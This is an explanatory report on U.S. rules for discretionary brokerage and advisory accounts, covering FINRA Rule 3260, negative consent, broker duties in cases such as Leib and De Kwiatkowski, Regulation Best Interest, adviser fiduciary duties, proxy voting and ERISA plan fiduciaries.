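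The SEC proposed new custody rules on October 1, 2026. Shaw (2026), in *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading*, reports that the rules are meant to let advisers trade with discretion without triggering the custody requirements. This would restore a clear line between the power to trade and the power to withdraw. The rules would also give advisers the option of holding clients' crypto assets themselves, so one firm could have both powers over assets that are unusually easy to move. The public can comment until December 7, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Investment Advisers Get Rule Extension for Secure Client Funds* (2026).

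### Revocation, death and incapacity

A client who revokes trading authority should tell the custodian as well as the adviser, so that the adviser does not keep apparent authority after the client's permission ends. Agency law does not generally require written notice, though a dated email makes it much easier to prove when the authority ended. Revocation does not undo past trades, close the account or sell anything, so the client keeps the same investments and has to decide what to do with them.

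Under Rule 3260, a replacement broker also needs a new authorization form if the client's old one named only the broker who left.

The client's death ends the agent's actual authority, but under the Restatement of Agency only once the agent has notice of it. If the client dies on Monday and the broker sells a stock on Tuesday without knowing, the broker still had authority to sell. Once the broker learns of the death, discretionary trading has to stop until someone with authority over the estate gives instructions. That can take weeks, and the account may go unmanaged in the meantime. A power of attorney does not prevent this gap, because it also ends at death.

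A client's incapacity is harder to deal with because it often develops gradually. Under the Restatement, incapacity ends the agent's authority only when the agent has notice that the loss of capacity is permanent or that a court has found the client incapable. A broker who notices that a client has become forgetful may therefore still have authority, but would be unwise to carry on as if nothing had changed.

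A durable power of attorney remains valid after the client loses capacity. Without one, the agent's authority to trade may end just when the client can no longer manage the account, and the family may have to ask a court to appoint someone. A durable power lets the agent continue, but the client can no longer check the statements or revoke the power, so it makes sense for a second person to receive copies of the statements.

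### When silence counts as consent

Rule 3260 allows negative consent, in which a firm gives notice and treats silence as agreement, for only one narrow kind of trade. A broker therefore cannot get discretionary authority by writing to clients, "I will start choosing your trades next month unless you object."

The exception covers bulk exchanges of money market funds, which hold short-term debt and try to keep a steady share price. Brokers often use them for clients' idle cash. A firm may move clients from one fund to another after a fund merger, a change of clearing firm (the firm that settles trades and holds accounts for other brokers), or a change in the fund it uses for idle cash. The letter must include a table comparing the funds' fees, a comparison of their investment objectives and a prospectus for the new fund. The firm must then wait at least 30 days before moving the clients.

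A client with $5,000 in the old fund usually ends up with $5,000 in a very similar one. The fee may be the main difference. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.5 percent, the client pays $15 more a year. That increase is worth knowing about, but it hardly justifies delaying the exchange for thousands of clients who don't reply to letters.

Firms also use negative consent to move whole accounts to another firm. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-03* (2026) keeps the general rule that the client must actively agree, but lets firms treat silence as consent in some bulk transfers, for example when a firm closes, merges or gives up its retail business. It also reminds firms to get clients' written authorization for such changes in advance, which they can do in the account-opening agreement. Individual brokers may not use negative consent to move their clients.

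Except in emergencies, such as a firm's sudden closure, clients should get at least 30 days' notice. The letter should explain the reason for the move, how to object, the deadline for objecting and what happens then. Clients who stay silent should not be charged for the transfer. Clients who object but don't find another firm may get only limited services from their old one, and their objection won't keep a closing firm open.

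Until April 1, 2026, firms usually sent draft letters to FINRA's staff and waited for a reply of "no objection". FINRA ended this practice because it caused delays in urgent cases, and will now check firms' use of negative consent through its regular examinations. A misleading letter is now more likely to reach clients before anyone at FINRA sees it. FINRA's predecessor warned in 2002 that firms might choose negative consent for convenience without seriously considering whether they could ask clients directly.

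FINRA notes that when an account moves to a new firm, the firm may still need the client's authorization before making a trade. By contrast, SIFMA describes advisory programs in which the sponsor can dismiss an investment manager, recommend a replacement and move the client's assets to the replacement if the client does not object in time. The client agreed to the program at the start, but the new manager can take over investment decisions without the client's explicit approval.

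### What FINRA proposed and what it kept

FINRA's 2009 proposal would have tightened several steps in Rule 3260. The client's authorization would have needed a date and the name of a natural person. A manager with discretion over the account would not have been allowed to accept it, approve its orders or review its trading. Firms would also have needed the client's dated written authorization before taking orders from anyone else, such as a spouse or an outside adviser.

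The Financial Services Institute (2009), which represents independent broker-dealers, generally supported the plan but objected to removing the signed extension for time and price discretion. It wanted signed permission to last as long as the client chose. The objection was fair because a signed document is better evidence than a phone call of what the client wanted.

FINRA published a revised version in 2015. It allowed electronic signatures for the client's authorization and the firm's approvals, and exempted accounts that paid only a flat or asset-based fee from the order-approval and review requirements. A broker who earns no commissions has less reason to trade too much, but could still trade without permission. If someone other than the client could place orders in the account, the revision also required that person's ink signature, or a copy of it, even if the client had to approve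 each order first.

SIFMA objected to the ink requirement. A client could open an account online with an electronic signature, but a relative with permission to trade in it would have to print a form, sign it, and mail or scan it. Firms would also have to collect ink signatures for existing accounts and refuse orders until they had them. SIFMA argued that clients would bear the cost, and said it had found no research showing that ink made people more accountable. It also argued that FINRA had no authority to require ink in private contracts, because a federal law from 2000 gave electronic signatures the same legal standing as handwritten ones.

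SIFMA represents the firms that would have paid to comply, but its objection to requiring ink signatures is convincing. Its broader claim, that the authorized person didn't need to sign at all, is weaker. A signature on file can help a firm establish who has permission to trade, which is useful even when excessive trading is not a concern.

SIFMA also wanted an exemption for Rule 10b5-1 plans, which executives set up in advance so they can trade their own company's shares without being accused of insider trading. It said these plans give the broker no meaningful discretion, but acknowledged that some let the broker vary the number of shares. Choosing the number of shares goes beyond time and price discretion.

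In the end FINRA adopted neither version. It moved the old NASD rule, *2510. Discretionary Accounts*, into its own rulebook as Rule 3260, effective May 8, 2019, changing only the cross-references. Rule 3260 has no exemption for fee-based accounts and doesn't explicitly ban brokers from approving their own orders, although FINRA's general supervision rule restricts people from supervising themselves. It also omits the word "dated", but this makes little difference for individual clients, because an SEC record rule requires firms to keep a dated signature from the client.

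According to the Federal Register notice, FINRA expected to later propose substantive changes to some or all of the transferred rules. In April 2025 it asked for comments on modernizing its rules more generally, and in its 2026 notice on negative consent it still invited further discussion.

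## What a broker owes when the client approves each trade

A broker without discretion owes the client care and honesty on each trade, but generally has no duty to watch the account between trades. Courts set that limit in cases over what clients could recover. Regulators have since raised the standard for recommendations, most recently with Regulation Best Interest, but have added few duties that apply between recommendations.

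### Duties that end with the trade

The usual list of a broker's duties comes from *Leib v. Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith*, a 1978 decision by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. In December 1971, Sheldon Leib, an accountant, put a $30,000 inheritance into a margin account, which let him borrow against his holdings to buy more. He gave his objectives as "growth" and "speculative". His broker, John Kulhavi, recommended nearly every stock, and Leib approved every trade. The two usually spoke four or five times a day. In 16 months Leib bought about $298,500 of securities, almost ten times his deposit, and ended with virtually nothing. Commissions and interest came to about $10,100, a third of his deposit.

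Leib argued that Kulhavi should have told him that this pattern of trading could not make money. The court ruled for the broker. In a non-discretionary account, it held, a broker must:

- study a security well enough before recommending it;
- carry out orders promptly and in the way that best serves the client;
- explain the risks of a particular purchase or sale;
- avoid self-dealing and disclose any personal interest in a recommended security;
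- not misrepresent facts that matter to the trade; and
- get the client's authorization before trading.

These duties end when the trade is complete. Suppose a broker recommends X on Monday, the client buys $20,000 of it, and on Thursday X announces that it has lost its largest customer. Before Monday's trade, the broker should have noticed that X depended on one customer and told the client about the risk. The broker has no legal duty to call on Thursday, though the court accepted that a good broker might well do so.

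None of the six duties concerns the overall pattern of trading, so Leib could win only by showing that Kulhavi controlled the account in practice. A broker with discretion, by contrast, is a fiduciary in a broad sense and must follow the market on the client's behalf. A federal appeals court affirmed the district court's ruling in 1981, and another appeals court called the case "seminal" in 1990.

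### De Kwiatkowski's currency bet

Henryk de Kwiatkowski, the founder of an airplane leasing and sales business, bet in late 1994 that the dollar would rise against four other currencies. He used futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Within a month he had 65,000 contracts covering $6.5 billion of currency. At one point he held 30 percent of all open contracts in some currencies on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. A 1 percent move in the dollar gained or cost him about $65 million.

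By December 21 he had made $228 million. He then lost $112 million on December 28, $98 million on January 9 and $70 million on January 19, but was still $34 million ahead. He carried on, and had a net loss of $215 million when he closed his last positions in early March 1995.

His account at the brokerage firm Bear Stearns was non-discretionary, but he had access to the firm's senior economists, and his broker often advised him several times a day. Three times when he was thinking of closing his position, people at the firm encouraged him to wait. He sued, arguing that the firm should have warned him about the special risks of such a large position, sent him a gloomier forecast that two of its salesmen had written, and told him to sell sooner. In May 2000 a jury rejected his claim for breach of fiduciary duty but found the firm negligent and awarded him $111.5 million. The trial judge added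 $53 million in interest.

In *De Kwiatkowski v. Bear, Stearns & Co.* (2002), the Second Circuit reversed a judgment for a client who had sued his broker, leaving him with nothing. De Kwiatkowski accepted that brokers ordinarily have no duty to offer advice between trades, but argued that Bear Stearns had taken on such a duty by advising him so often. The court held that giving advice is a normal part of a broker's work, and that doing so on one occasion does not create a duty to do so on the next. He had also signed agreements that made him solely responsible for his investments. If giving advice did create a continuing duty, a client could recover losses by finding, with hindsight, some fact that the broker had not passed on.

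De Kwiatkowski also had evidence that Bear Stearns's own practice called for a new risk analysis whenever a client's position changed materially. The court refused to treat a firm's internal rules as legal duties, because that would penalize firms for setting themselves higher standards than the law requires. This concern is sensible, but the ruling means that a client may choose a firm for standards the firm has no legal duty to meet.

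His best argument concerned Friday, March 3, when the firm advised him to hold on over the weekend. The dollar fell on Sunday, and his expert put the cost of waiting at $53 million. But nobody knew on Friday which way the dollar would move, and the court held that an honest opinion is not negligent just because it turns out to be wrong. On the missing warnings, the court thought that Bear Stearns could have told him nothing about the risks that he had not already learned, since he had lost $280 million in three separate days by January 19.

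That Friday morning, the firm had also tried to reach him for permission to sell 18,000 contracts because he needed to put up more collateral. He was unavailable, so the firm sold them, as the account agreement allowed, and got his approval later that day. A non-discretionary account can therefore let a broker protect the firm by trading without asking, even though the broker has no matching duty to protect the client.

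Under the decision, a client can still win a case against a broker on several grounds. Courts had already held brokers liable for trading without authorization, for withholding facts that mattered to a particular trade, for breaking disclosure rules when opening the account, and for advice that was reckless or unsound when they gave it. A wider duty can also arise in "special circumstances" that make the client dependent on the broker. The court's examples were a client with impaired faculties, one whose relationship with the broker is closer than arm's length, and one who understands so little that the broker has de facto control.

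De Kwiatkowski's account was unusual, but his wealth and experience counted against him. Paul, Weiss (2002), a law firm that had filed a brief supporting Bear Stearns, reads the exception as limited to cases in which a client's vulnerability lets the broker effectively take control. The court's examples largely support this narrow reading.

### The three parts of suitability

FINRA's *2111. Suitability* governs the quality of a recommendation, whether or not the client later sues. It has three parts:

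- **Reasonable-basis suitability.** The broker must understand the investment and reasonably believe that it suits at least some investors. A broker who doesn't understand how a complex bond pays out breaks the rule by recommending it, even if the bond does well.
- **Customer-specific suitability.** The investment must suit this client, given their age, finances, other investments, tax status, goals, experience, time horizon, need for cash and tolerance for risk.
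- **Quantitative suitability.** A series of recommended trades must not be excessive when taken together, even if each one is suitable alone.

Shares in X might suit many investors, so a broker who has studied the company can satisfy the first part. But the broker would fail the second part by recommending them to a client who needs the whole $100,000 for a house next month.

Brokers cannot disclaim these duties, even with a form in which the client accepts all responsibility. The rule covers advice to hold a security as well as advice to buy or sell, but according to FINRA's guidance, a broker who says nothing about a holding has not recommended keeping it.

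FINRA relaxes a broker's duty to an institutional client only when whoever approves the trade can judge it. The broker does not have to check whether a recommendation fits the institution if the broker reasonably believes the institution can evaluate the risks independently and the institution confirms that it is using its own judgment. If the institution has handed its decisions to an adviser, both conditions apply to the adviser instead.

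Since June 30, 2020, Rule 2111 has not applied to recommendations covered by Regulation Best Interest. It still applies to other recommendations, such as those to a company investing its spare cash.

### The four obligations of Regulation Best Interest

The eCFR's *Regulation best interest* requires brokers to act in a retail client's best interest when they make a recommendation, without placing their own interest ahead of the client's. A retail client is a person of any wealth, or that person's legal representative, who uses the recommendation mainly for personal, family or household purposes. De Kwiatkowski would have qualified if he had been buying shares for himself, but the rule covers only securities, so it would not have applied to his currency futures.

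A broker must meet four obligations. The disclosure obligation requires the broker to tell the client in writing, before or when making a recommendation, about the broker's role, the fees, the limits of the service and any material conflicts of interest.

The care obligation has the same three parts as suitability, but it requires recommendations to be in the client's best interest, not just suitable, and it explicitly includes costs. The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), a compliance guide for small firms, adds that brokers should consider reasonably available alternatives their firm offers. Suppose a firm sells two funds that track the same index, one charging 0.1 percent a year and the other 0.8 percent. On $20,000, the annual fees are $20 and $160. Either fund might be suitable, but a broker would struggle to show that the expensive one was in the client's best interest.

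The conflict of interest obligation applies to the firm, which must have written procedures to identify conflicts and at least disclose them, and to mitigate those that give individual brokers an incentive to put themselves or the firm ahead of the client. The firm must also eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses tied to selling specific securities within a limited period, though ordinary commissions are still allowed. The compliance obligation requires written procedures for following the rest of the rule.

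The care obligation also partly addresses the problem that defeated Leib's claim. Brokers must consider whether a series of recommended trades is excessive even if the client controls the account. A regulator today could therefore question Kulhavi's recommendations without first proving that he controlled the account. The rule covers only recommended trades, so it would not have helped Leib if he had chosen the trades himself.

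### No duty to monitor

Regulation Best Interest does not require a broker to monitor the client's account, but the broker must disclose whether they will. According to the SEC, if the broker and client have agreed on periodic reviews, silence at a scheduled review counts as a recommendation to hold. The broker therefore needs a reasonable basis for saying nothing, although FINRA's suitability rule does not require one. A broker who reviews the account without such an agreement does not take on this duty.

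Agreed reviews still leave long gaps. If the broker reviews the account on March 31 and June 30, and X announces bad news on April 10, the rule does not require the broker to call the client before the June review. The SEC judges a recommendation by what the broker could reasonably have believed when making it, so a later fall in X does not make the March advice a violation.

### The challenge in XY Planning Network

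Critics of Regulation Best Interest mainly object that it is weaker than an investment adviser's fiduciary duty and that clients cannot tell the difference. Part of the dispute is about wording. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, contains a standard under which brokers would act "without regard to" their own interests. SIFMA's *Regulation Best Interest* notes that the SEC instead told brokers not to place their interests "ahead of" the client's. If two funds are equally good for the client and one pays the broker more, the SEC's wording seems to let the broker recommend that one after disclosing the conflict. The Dodd-Frank wording would require the broker to ignore the payment.

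The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, argued in a court brief that Congress wanted the two standards harmonized, and that the SEC had merely written the old difference into a new rule. The Consumer Federation of America's *Amicus Brief Filed by CFA and Better Markets* (2020) also urged the court to set the rule aside. Gupta Wessler (2020), the law firm for two of the challengers, made consumer confusion part of its case. Clients might understandably be confused, since many brokers are also registered as advisers and "best interest" sounds like fiduciary duty.

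The SEC responded to the confusion by requiring more disclosure. FINRA's *SEC Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI)* explains that firms must give retail clients a short relationship summary called Form CRS. The SEC also presumes that brokers who call themselves "advisers" without being registered as such are violating the disclosure obligation. These measures do less for a client whose broker is also registered as an adviser, because that person may use the title and can switch between the two roles.

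It answered the demand for a single standard by arguing that the change would raise brokers' costs, which clients would end up paying, and reduce clients' choice of services. This argument has some merit. A client who buys a $20,000 fund and keeps it for ten years might pay a single 2 percent commission of $400. An adviser charging 1 percent a year would cost about $2,000 over the same period if the fund's value did not change. The adviser's fee would pay for ongoing attention, which some clients don't need.

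The challengers were an organization of investment advisers, an individual advisory firm, seven states and the District of Columbia, according to Cahill's *Second Circuit Rejects Challenge to SECs Regulation Best Interest* (2020). The advisers compete with brokers, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome as well as a principled objection.

They lost on June 26, 2020, four days before firms had to comply. In *XY Planning Network, LLC v. Securities Exchange Commission* (2020), the Second Circuit held that Dodd-Frank allowed the SEC to write such a rule and did not require it to adopt a uniform standard. The court also found the SEC's reasoning adequate, with one judge dissenting in part. As Manatt's *Tuning Out Harmony* points out, the court did not decide whether separate standards were wise. The ruling settled that the rule is lawful, but the problem of confused clients remains.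 As of August 2026, the SEC had not amended the rule's text.

### When the broker controls the account in practice

Clients who want more than trade-by-trade duties from a broker without discretion usually have to prove de facto control. If they succeed, the broker owes them the same duties as if the account had been discretionary from the start. *Leib* lists four factors that courts weigh:

- the client's age, education, intelligence and investment experience;
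- any social or personal relationship between client and broker;
- whether many trades took place without the client's prior approval; and
- how often the two discussed the account, since frequent discussion suggests that the client kept control.

The first factor matters most in the Fourth Circuit's *Carras v. Burns* (1975). Two of Gus Carras's children, as executors of his estate, had taken over an account worth about $530,000 after its debts. It lost nearly all its value in 14 months. The son approved every trade, but the executors said they had relied on the broker. The trial judge told the jury that the claim required both that the executors lacked the ability to manage the account and that they had given the broker complete control. The appeals court held that this test was too strict and ordered a new trial. A client's lack of competence can be enough to infer that the broker had control,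 but clients who understand their own interests keep control even if they simply go along with the broker.

The client in the Ninth Circuit's *Follansbee v. Davis Skaggs & Co Inc* (1982) was clearly able to judge his broker's recommendations. Merrill Follansbee was a Presbyterian minister with an economics degree. He read company reports, valued his holdings every week and went to most of his broker's investment seminars. He sometimes turned down the broker's suggestions, and he put $10,000 into a cattle-feeding venture against the broker's advice. The trial judge found that the broker controlled the account. The appeals court reversed that finding, holding that a client has control if he has the intelligence and understanding to evaluate a recommendation and reject a bad one. A client who usually follows the broker's advice may still control the account, since few people would stay with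 a broker whose judgment they didn't trust.

### Two clients who always say yes

Suppose a broker recommends 40 trades in a year to each of two clients, and both approve all 40. One is a retired auditor who can read a company's accounts. The other has just inherited $100,000, has never owned a share and cannot tell a sensible trade from a foolish one. Under *Follansbee*, the auditor controls the account and the heir probably does not, even though the written record of approvals is the same for both. The broker owes the auditor only the duties that come with each trade, but must manage the heir's account according to the heir's needs and explain the likely effect of trading so often.

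Leib was much like the auditor, while Bertha Hecht was closer to the heir. Hecht was the client in *Hecht v. Harris, Upham & Co.*, decided in 1968 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She was a 77-year-old widow who had worked as a housekeeper and tutor, and most of her money came from her husband's estate. Her account fell from about $533,000 to $251,000 in less than seven years, partly because of withdrawals, while share prices generally rose. Her broker, Asa Wilder, made more than 10,000 trades, nearly six per trading day, and Hecht paid about $189,000 in commissions and markups.

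Hecht received a confirmation of every trade and a statement every month, and Wilder phoned her almost every weekday morning. Under the fourth factor in *Leib*, frequent conversations suggest that the client is in control, but they are good evidence of this only if the client can contribute some judgment of their own. Wilder used his visits to collect Hecht's trade confirmations, and his yearly summaries emphasized gains.

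The court treated Hecht's silence as acceptance only of what she was able to understand. She knew enough to see that Wilder was trading actively and speculating in commodities, and she let this continue for years without complaint, so she could not recover on the ground that such trading was unsuitable for her. But she could not tell whether the amount of trading was excessive, so her silence did not bar her claim for churning.

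Even a client who can judge each trade may miss their combined cost. If each of the 40 trades carries a $150 commission, the year's commissions come to $6,000, or 6 percent of a $100,000 account. The auditor can easily add this up, but the heir may not notice the total because each charge is modest and appears on a separate slip.

A weakness of the *Follansbee* test is that it depends on whether clients can evaluate recommendations, not whether they do. Under the test, an auditor who approves all 40 trades without reading anything is still in control. This result is defensible, because otherwise capable clients could keep their gains and blame the broker for their losses. But ability alone is not quite enough, since the information available to the client also matters under *Carras*. Even an auditor cannot properly evaluate a recommendation based on false figures.

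Formal approval therefore protects clients only if they can evaluate what they are approving. Regulation Best Interest helps the heir somewhat, because the broker must take inexperience into account in each recommendation. To hold the broker to the wider duties of a discretionary account, the heir would have to prove that the broker had de facto control, probably after losing the money, and the broker could cite 40 recorded approvals as evidence against the claim.

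## What an adviser owes when the adviser decides

Federal law treats every investment adviser as a fiduciary, with duties of care and loyalty that cover the whole relationship, so clients do not have to prove that the adviser controlled the account. Those duties require more of an adviser who manages an account with discretion than of one who writes a single financial plan, because the discretionary adviser has agreed to do more.

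The duty rests on section 206 of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which bans fraud but does not use the word "fiduciary". Its first paragraph prohibits schemes to defraud clients, and its second prohibits any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on them. Under the third, an adviser who wants to sell a client something from the adviser's own holdings must say so in writing and get the client's consent before the trade is complete, so even an adviser with full discretion has to ask. The fourth, which Congress added in 1960, lets the SEC write rules against fraudulent practices.

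### The newsletter case

Capital Gains Research Bureau published a monthly investment newsletter for about 5,000 subscribers at $18 a year. On six occasions in 1960 it bought shares, recommended them as a long-term investment, and sold its own at a profit when the price rose a few days later. The SEC asked for an injunction that would make the firm disclose this practice, known as scalping. The lower courts refused because the SEC had not shown that the firm meant to harm its subscribers or that any of them had lost money.

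The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc* (1963), with Justice Harlan dissenting. It relied on the SEC study that had led to the 1940 Act, in which leading advisers said that self-interest often influenced advice unconsciously. A publisher who stands to gain from a quick rise in a stock may sincerely believe that the stock is a good long-term investment. If the SEC had to prove a dishonest motive, it could do little about such advice. The Court concluded that Congress wanted "to eliminate, or at least to expose" advisers' conflicts of interest, and that an adviser, as a fiduciary, must disclose all material facts fully and fairly.

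The SEC can now win a case under the second paragraph of section 206 by proving negligence, but under the first paragraph it must prove scienter, meaning intent or recklessness.

The newsletter did not manage anyone's money, and its readers were free to ignore it. Scalping would be easier for an adviser with discretion, who does not have to persuade anyone to buy. An adviser who plans to put $8,000 of Y into each of 200 accounts knows that $1.6 million of orders is coming and could first buy some Y for their own account.

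### The duty of care

The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) is the fullest official account of the duty. Some commenters on the draft wanted a formal rule, but the SEC preferred to state principles because advisers range from planners who charge a single fee to managers of very large funds. The interpretation divides the duty of care into three parts.

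First, advice must be in the client's best interest. The adviser must find out about a retail client's finances, experience and goals, and generally keep that information up to date. If the client with $100,000 has retired, for example, last year's answers about risk may no longer be a sound basis for choosing investments. The adviser must also investigate an investment before buying or recommending it. The adviser must consider cost but does not have to choose the cheapest product, and would breach the duty by choosing it on cost alone.

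Second, an adviser who selects the brokers that carry out the client's trades must seek best execution, which means the most favorable total result under the circumstances. This duty applies mainly to discretionary accounts. Suppose the adviser is selling 400 shares of X. One broker charges no commission and gets $49.90 a share, or $19,960. Another charges $5 and gets $50 a share, which leaves the client with $19,995, or $35 more despite the commission. Since a single trade doesn't show which broker is usually better, the adviser has to review execution quality periodically.

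Third, the adviser must monitor the account as often as the client's interest requires, given what the two have agreed. An adviser who receives a yearly percentage of the assets has a relatively extensive duty to monitor. One who prepares a single plan for a single fee probably has none, unless the adviser and client agreed otherwise. The duty comes from the ongoing relationship, so it also applies to an adviser who needs approval for each trade. It covers the type of account as well as the investments in it, so an ongoing adviser should notice when a client would be better off paying commissions instead of a yearly fee, even though the adviser would lose that fee.

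If X announces on April 10 that it has lost its largest customer, the consequences differ as follows:

| Who the client has hired | Duty to watch the account | After the news about X |
|---|---|---|
| Broker who has agreed to quarterly reviews | At the scheduled reviews | May wait until the June review |
| Adviser who wrote one plan for one fee | Usually none | Need not do anything |
| Ongoing adviser without discretion | Yes | Should consider whether to recommend a sale, and contact the client if so |
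| Ongoing adviser with discretion | Yes | Should consider whether to sell, and can do so at once |

An adviser and client may agree on less frequent monitoring, such as once a quarter. The adviser then has to explain what this means, including whether anyone will look at the account between reviews if the market falls sharply.

### The duty of loyalty

An adviser must not place its own interest ahead of the client's. The SEC's draft would have required the adviser to put the client's interest "first". SIFMA's asset management group objected that this was a different standard, and the SEC returned to its older wording. The final text resembles Regulation Best Interest on this point but applies to the whole relationship, not just to recommendations.

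The adviser must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it specifically enough for the client to accept or reject it. Telling a client that the firm "may" receive payments from a fund company is inadequate if the firm already receives them. The SEC brought a case against an adviser, The Robare Group, over similar wording. "May" is acceptable for a conflict that does not yet exist but might arise.

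Advisers who manage many accounts also face conflicts between clients. If only $50,000 of a promising new bond is available and 20 clients could use it, the adviser does not have to give each of them $2,500. But the adviser must disclose how the firm allocates such opportunities, and the method must not prevent the firm from serving each client's best interest.

Consent can be implicit. A client who receives the firm's brochure, the disclosure document that advisers must provide, and then signs or continues the advisory agreement may have consented to the conflicts the brochure describes. The adviser does not have to check that the client understood them, but cannot rely on the consent if the adviser knew, or should have known, that the client did not understand. When a conflict is too complicated to explain to a retail client, the adviser must eliminate it or reduce it until it can be explained.

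A client's valid consent to a conflict prevents the conflict itself from being a breach, but the adviser must still give advice that is in the client's best interest. If a client agrees that the adviser may buy the firm's own funds for the account, the adviser would still breach that duty by buying one that was plainly wrong for the client.

### Narrowing the duty without waiving it

The client and adviser can agree on what the adviser will do, and the duty then applies to that work. A pension fund might hire an adviser to manage only its high-quality bonds. The adviser needs to understand what the fund wants from those bonds, but does not have to ask whether the fund owns too many shares elsewhere. Written limits on a mandate work the same way. If the client forbids tobacco shares, the adviser is not at fault for missing a rise in their price.

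An agreement cannot remove the fiduciary duty itself. The SEC gives examples of terms that would violate the Advisers Act, however sophisticated the client is: a statement that the adviser will not act as a fiduciary, a blanket waiver of all conflicts, and a waiver of any specific obligation under the Act. The Restatement of Agency, which the SEC cites, gives a good reason to distinguish broad waivers from narrower consent. A client can consider the risks of a particular transaction or type of conduct before consenting to it, but cannot foresee how an agent might use a general release.

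Some agreements contain a hedge clause, which limits the adviser's liability. The SEC's view is that an adviser may rarely, if ever, use one with a retail client to disclaim liability that the client cannot legally waive. Adding a sentence that preserves the client's legal rights usually does not solve the problem, because a client who reads that the adviser is not liable may never consult a lawyer. Whether an adviser may use such a clause with an institutional client depends on the facts.

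### Whether an adviser has to vote

Proxy voting shows how much room an agreement leaves. Shareholders vote on directors, mergers and various proposals, usually by proxy, and clients who delegate investment decisions often delegate these votes too. Many advisers came to believe they had to cast every vote. Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, disputed this in a January 2026 speech, reproduced in full in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026). He was giving his own views, not the SEC's.

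Daly noted that the SEC's 2003 release on proxy voting described voting as part of the duty of care, but also said an adviser could properly abstain when a vote would cost the client more than it was worth. Guidance from August 2019 went further and let the client and adviser agree that the adviser would vote only in limited circumstances, or not at all. Daly thought not voting made sense for many managers who trade on statistical models, and that index fund managers should consider whether voting fits a mandate to track an index. He expected managers who pick companies on their merits to vote on important matters, at least for their main holdings.

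The cost argument against voting is strong for a small account. If a client owns $8,000 of a company worth $8 billion, the client has a millionth of the votes, and an hour of the adviser's time costs far more than those votes are likely to be worth. The argument is weaker for a manager with 4,000 such clients, because the manager can spread the cost of one hour's research across all of them. It is also harder to apply to index funds, which cannot sell their shares in a badly run company while it remains in the index, so voting is one of the few ways they can protect their investors.

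Daly was more worried about advisers who vote without exercising judgment. Many of them hire a proxy advisor, a firm that researches votes and recommends how to cast them, and follow its recommendations by default. They can override these, but Daly doubted that clients benefit from an adviser's expertise if the adviser's votes on non-routine matters nearly always match the proxy advisor's standard policy. His concern was partly political. The speech followed an executive order from President Trump against what it called "radical politically-motivated agendas" at proxy advisors. But the problem exists whatever the politics of the recommendations. A similar problem arises when a client approves every trade a broker suggests.

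He also suggested that AI agents could read hundreds of proxy statements, compare them with the adviser's stated values and recommend votes at almost no cost, provided people reviewed the output. This would weaken the argument that voting costs too much, but it could also give advisers a new default to follow without thinking.

Daly said that managers were still in a "business-as-usual" mode by the summer (Debevoise, *Director Daly's Remarks Highlight Division of Investment Management Priorities*, 2026).

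### Who answers for a retirement plan's investments

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs most private employers' retirement plans, separates deciding from advising more sharply than the Advisers Act does. The employer usually appoints a committee to choose the funds that employees can invest in. The committee can hire a "3(21)" adviser, who recommends funds, or a "3(38)" manager, who chooses them. The names come from the paragraphs of ERISA that define the two roles.

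The name "3(21) adviser" is slightly misleading. In practice, people use it for someone who only gives advice. But under paragraph 3(21), in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, anyone who controls a plan's assets or gives the plan investment advice for a fee is a fiduciary, so a 3(38) manager also meets the 3(21) definition. National Law Review's *Why Your 401(k) Plan May Want to Retain an Investment Manager* (2026) explains that a 3(38) manager is generally a registered investment adviser that has power over the assets and has acknowledged in writing that it is a fiduciary.

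Suppose a fund in the plan has done badly for three years. A 3(21) adviser recommends a replacement and the committee votes on it. If the choice was careless, the committee is responsible for the decision and the adviser for the advice. A 3(38) manager replaces the fund without a vote and takes on most of the liability for the choice. The committee is still responsible for choosing the manager carefully and monitoring its work.

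The text of the law leaves some doubt about how much liability shifts to an appointed manager. The U.S. Code's *Liability for breach of co-fiduciary* protects a "trustee" from liability for the manager's acts, but committee members are often not trustees. In *Perez v. WPN*, the Labor Department argued that the protection therefore did not cover a plan's committee. According to the law firm Hodgson Russ, the court sided with the committee on the claims that it had failed to invest the assets and that it was liable for the manager's breach.

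A recent case over the retirement plan of the casino company Caesars illustrates the division. The plan held the savings of more than 40,000 current and former employees. In 2016 its committee hired a consultant, compared five candidates, interviewed three finalists and chose Russell Investments as its 3(38) manager. Russell took over in August 2017 and moved the savings into its own funds. Employees sued, alleging that the change had cost them more than $100 million in investment earnings.

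In *Wanek v. Russell Investments Trust Company* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada ruled for the committee without a trial, because the committee had chosen and overseen Russell carefully, but it sent the claims against Russell to trial. Russell argued that it had no reason to favor its own funds, since its fee was the same whichever funds it chose. But the employees had found an internal email that read "Caesars would be a huge DC win and we need AUM", meaning that Russell wanted the plan's business and more assets under management. Other investors had been leaving Russell's funds, according to the complaint, and the plan brought in $1.4 billion. A fee that does not depend on the manager's choice removes one conflict, but the manager may have other reasons to prefer its own products.

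The decision may encourage employers to hand over discretion, though National Law Review cautions that it is novel and other courts may not follow it.

### The Labor Department's fiduciary rule

The law is clear that someone who controls a plan's assets is a fiduciary. The long dispute over the Labor Department's "fiduciary rule" concerns people who only give advice, such as a broker who tells a departing employee to move money from a 401(k) plan into an individual retirement account.

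Under a five-part test from 1975, a person who gives investment advice for a fee is a fiduciary only if the advice concerns the value of investments or whether to buy or sell them, is individualized, is given regularly, follows from a mutual agreement, and will be a primary basis for the plan's decisions. The broker in the example usually fails this test because a single recommendation is not regular advice. The best argument for a broader test is that, for many people, whether to follow that recommendation is the largest financial decision they will ever make.

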